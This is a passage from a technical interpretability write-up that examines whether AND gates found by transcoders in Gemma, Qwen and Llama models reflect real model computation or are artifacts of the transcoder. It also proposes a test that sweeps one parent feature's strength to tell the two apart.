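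With a cut-off of 0.7, neuron features made up the following shares of active features in the 13 transcoders tested. The sparser versions have fewer features active at a time than the denser ones.

| Transcoder | First half of layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, denser | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, denser | 41% | 59% |
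| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 43% | 35% |

The share exceeds half in the later layers of seven transcoders, and it falls with depth in only two. Neuron features are a much smaller part of the dictionary, between 4 and 31 per cent in the second half of the layers, but they fire far more often than other features. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40 per cent of the feature nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder tested except the one for Llama 3.2 1B, where they make up about 38 per cent.

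If the child in a suspected gate is a neuron feature, its input and output directions are close to those of a real neuron, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. But a match in direction is not evidence about the feature's threshold. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, even though the comparison counted a neuron as firing only when it was among the 32 strongest at that token. The neuron itself has no cut-off, and its output shrinks gradually towards zero.

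A gated neuron can still be an AND gate, because it multiplies $\sigma(g)$ by $u$. Suppose the Texas parent adds 3 to $g$ and nothing to $u$, and the capital parent adds 3 to $u$ and nothing to $g$, with no other input. With the version of $\sigma$ that Llama and Qwen use, $\sigma(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, the neuron outputs about 8.6. If either parent is missing, it outputs exactly 0. Both parents are necessary, but there is no threshold, and halving the Texas parent's contribution lowers the output smoothly to about 3.7.

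Now suppose that each parent adds 1.5 to both readings. The neuron's output is still 8.6 with both parents, but about 1.8 with either parent alone. A transcoder feature that reads the sum of the two directions receives 3 from each parent in both cases. With a threshold of 4, the feature would be an AND gate in both cases, but the neuron's output falls to zero when one parent is missing only in the first case.

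Features that match no single neuron are harder to trust than those that do, called neuron features here. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly, with the MLP's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features. They also trained TopK transcoders twice from different random starting points. At most of the dictionary sizes they tried, most of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features.

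Despite this evidence, gates in the other features could still belong to the model. In JumpReLU transcoders, a large group of features recurred across training runs without matching any neuron, and the study doesn't explain them. A feature could also represent a gate spread over many neurons, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. For a word meaning "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons that each respond to several concepts. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded more selectively to the colour.

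### How a transcoder can create a gate

The sparsity penalty can reward gates even when the MLP is purely additive. Suppose that the MLP writes a vector $p$ when a text mentions Texas, a vector $q$ when it mentions a capital, and $p + q$ when it mentions both. Two transcoder features, one for each vector, reproduce this perfectly, but on a text with both, the penalty is $2\lambda$. Three features can do it with only one active at a time:

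| Feature | Fires for | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas only | Texas and not capital | $p$ |
| Capital only | capital and not Texas | $q$ |
| Both | Texas and capital | $p + q$ |

The penalty on texts with both falls to $\lambda$, and the reconstruction remains perfect. The transcoder now contains an AND gate and two AND-NOT gates, none of which exists in the MLP. This version has a lower loss if the combination is common enough to justify a separate feature.

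Something similar happens when a specific feature takes over the role of a general one, which researchers call feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The model may represent the concept of an American city in every case, with other transcoder features covering the two exceptions. But if we looked only at this feature, we might conclude that New York inhibits the concept.

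Cross-layer transcoders can also merge several steps of the model into one feature. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT graph leaves out an exchange in which features for the city and for Denmark reinforce one another. A series of gentle steps can look like a sharp threshold when a single feature replaces them. For example, if each of three layers squares its input, an input of 1 stays at 1 but an input of 0.7 shrinks to 0.06. The near-cut-off is then a real property of the whole chain, not of the MLP at the child's layer. In a preliminary analysis of two CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that rely more on writing to later layers tend to match single neurons less well.

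Error nodes can hide a false jump. Suppose removing the capital parent lowers the child's activation from 1.4 to 0, while the MLP's real output along the child's decoder direction falls only from 1.4 to 0.9. The reconstruction error along that direction then grows from 0 to 0.9 and makes up the difference. The graph keeps the error at its original value, so it attributes the full drop of 1.4 to the gate. Li's output-patching test failed for a related reason. The change in reconstruction error offset much of the switching.

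### How well the replacement model predicts changes

If many gates were artefacts, the local replacement model should respond to interventions differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models' responses when they added a feature's encoder direction, added a random direction, or changed an earlier feature at one token position. Attention patterns stayed fixed in both models, but features in the replacement model could switch on or off. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

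The two figures fit together. If two effects have the same size and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between them, divided by the squared size of either, is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The typical error after one layer is therefore what we would expect if the replacement model got the size of the effect right but missed its direction by about 37 degrees. The discrepancies compound over further layers and affect the size much more than the direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew somewhat faster over several.

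These averages are good enough to make the graph a useful source of hypotheses, but they can't show whether a particular threshold is real. A misplaced threshold adds to the error only when an intervention crosses it, and its contribution is mixed with errors from poor reconstruction and frozen normalisation.

### Choosing how much features interact

The number of apparent gates may also depend on how researchers train the dictionary. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) provides evidence from crosscoders, which use one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. For each MLP neuron and each input, the study finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input in absolute terms, and counts the contributions of all the other features as interaction.

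In ordinary crosscoders trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied 30 per cent of the total on average. Adding a penalty on the other features' contributions raised that share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, to 80 per cent with a 20 per cent increase, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase. Pythia models of different sizes showed similar trade-offs.

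The penalty does harm that reconstruction loss doesn't measure. At the penalty that gave an 80 per cent share, putting the crosscoder's reconstruction of the second layer back into the model recovered only half as much performance as it did without the penalty. With a milder penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent in the ordinary crosscoder.

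This measure doesn't count AND gates, because it treats two features that feed the same neuron as interacting even if the neuron only adds their inputs. It does show that the same model can be described using features that often feed the same neurons or features that rarely do, with nearly the same reconstruction loss up to a point. If an earlier feature already represents "capital of Texas", a later feature can have it as its only important parent, and the gate between Texas and capital disappears from that part of the graph.

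### Varying one parent's strength

To separate a real gate from an artefact, we can bypass the child's activation and measure what the original MLP does. For a per-layer transcoder, the test has four steps:

1. Multiply the Texas parent's activation by a factor $\alpha$ and carry the change to the child's layer through the frozen attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The MLP's input then moves in a straight line as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.
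2. At each value of $\alpha$, let the original MLP compute its output $y(\alpha)$.
3. Measure how far this output lies along the child's decoder direction $d$, relative to the output $y_0$ with both parents removed:

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{d \cdot \left(y(\alpha) - y_0\right)}{\|d\|^2}.$$

4. Repeat the sweep with the capital parent removed.

For the child with edges of 0.9 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1.0, the transcoder predicts a jump when the Texas parent reaches 56 per cent of its strength. The next table compares this prediction with three ways the MLP might behave, each scaled to give 1.4 when both parents are at full strength.

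| Response along $d$ | Texas at 0 | At 50% | At 60% | At 100% | At 100%, no capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (transcoder's prediction) | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Bend | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0 |

A bend near 56 per cent would mean that the model has its own threshold at about the same point, although its output rises continuously from zero. The bend may be gradual because the model's neurons have smooth activation functions. If the response is a straight line with the same slope in both sweeps, the MLP adds the two inputs and the gate is an artefact of the transcoder.

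Multiplication also gives a straight line in the first sweep, so a researcher who ran only that sweep could mistake the gate for addition. In the second sweep, without the capital parent, multiplication gives a flat line at zero. In that case the model has a real AND gate, but the transcoder approximates the product with a threshold.

Other features may write partly along $d$, so we should compare $r(\alpha)$ with the transcoder's whole reconstruction along that direction as well as with the child's contribution. In the three-feature example, the "both" feature switches off as the Texas parent weakens, but "capital only" switches on, and the total can stay close to the MLP's output. The child would then be a gate inside the transcoder, even though the transcoder as a whole accurately reproduces the output of an additive MLP.

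A CLT child needs a separate curve for each layer it writes to, using the decoder direction for that layer. For the later layers, the MLPs in between must also respond, so a bend in those curves could come from any of these MLPs. If attention and normalisation are then allowed to change too, any further difference between the curves would show how much the frozen parts of the graph matter for this gate.
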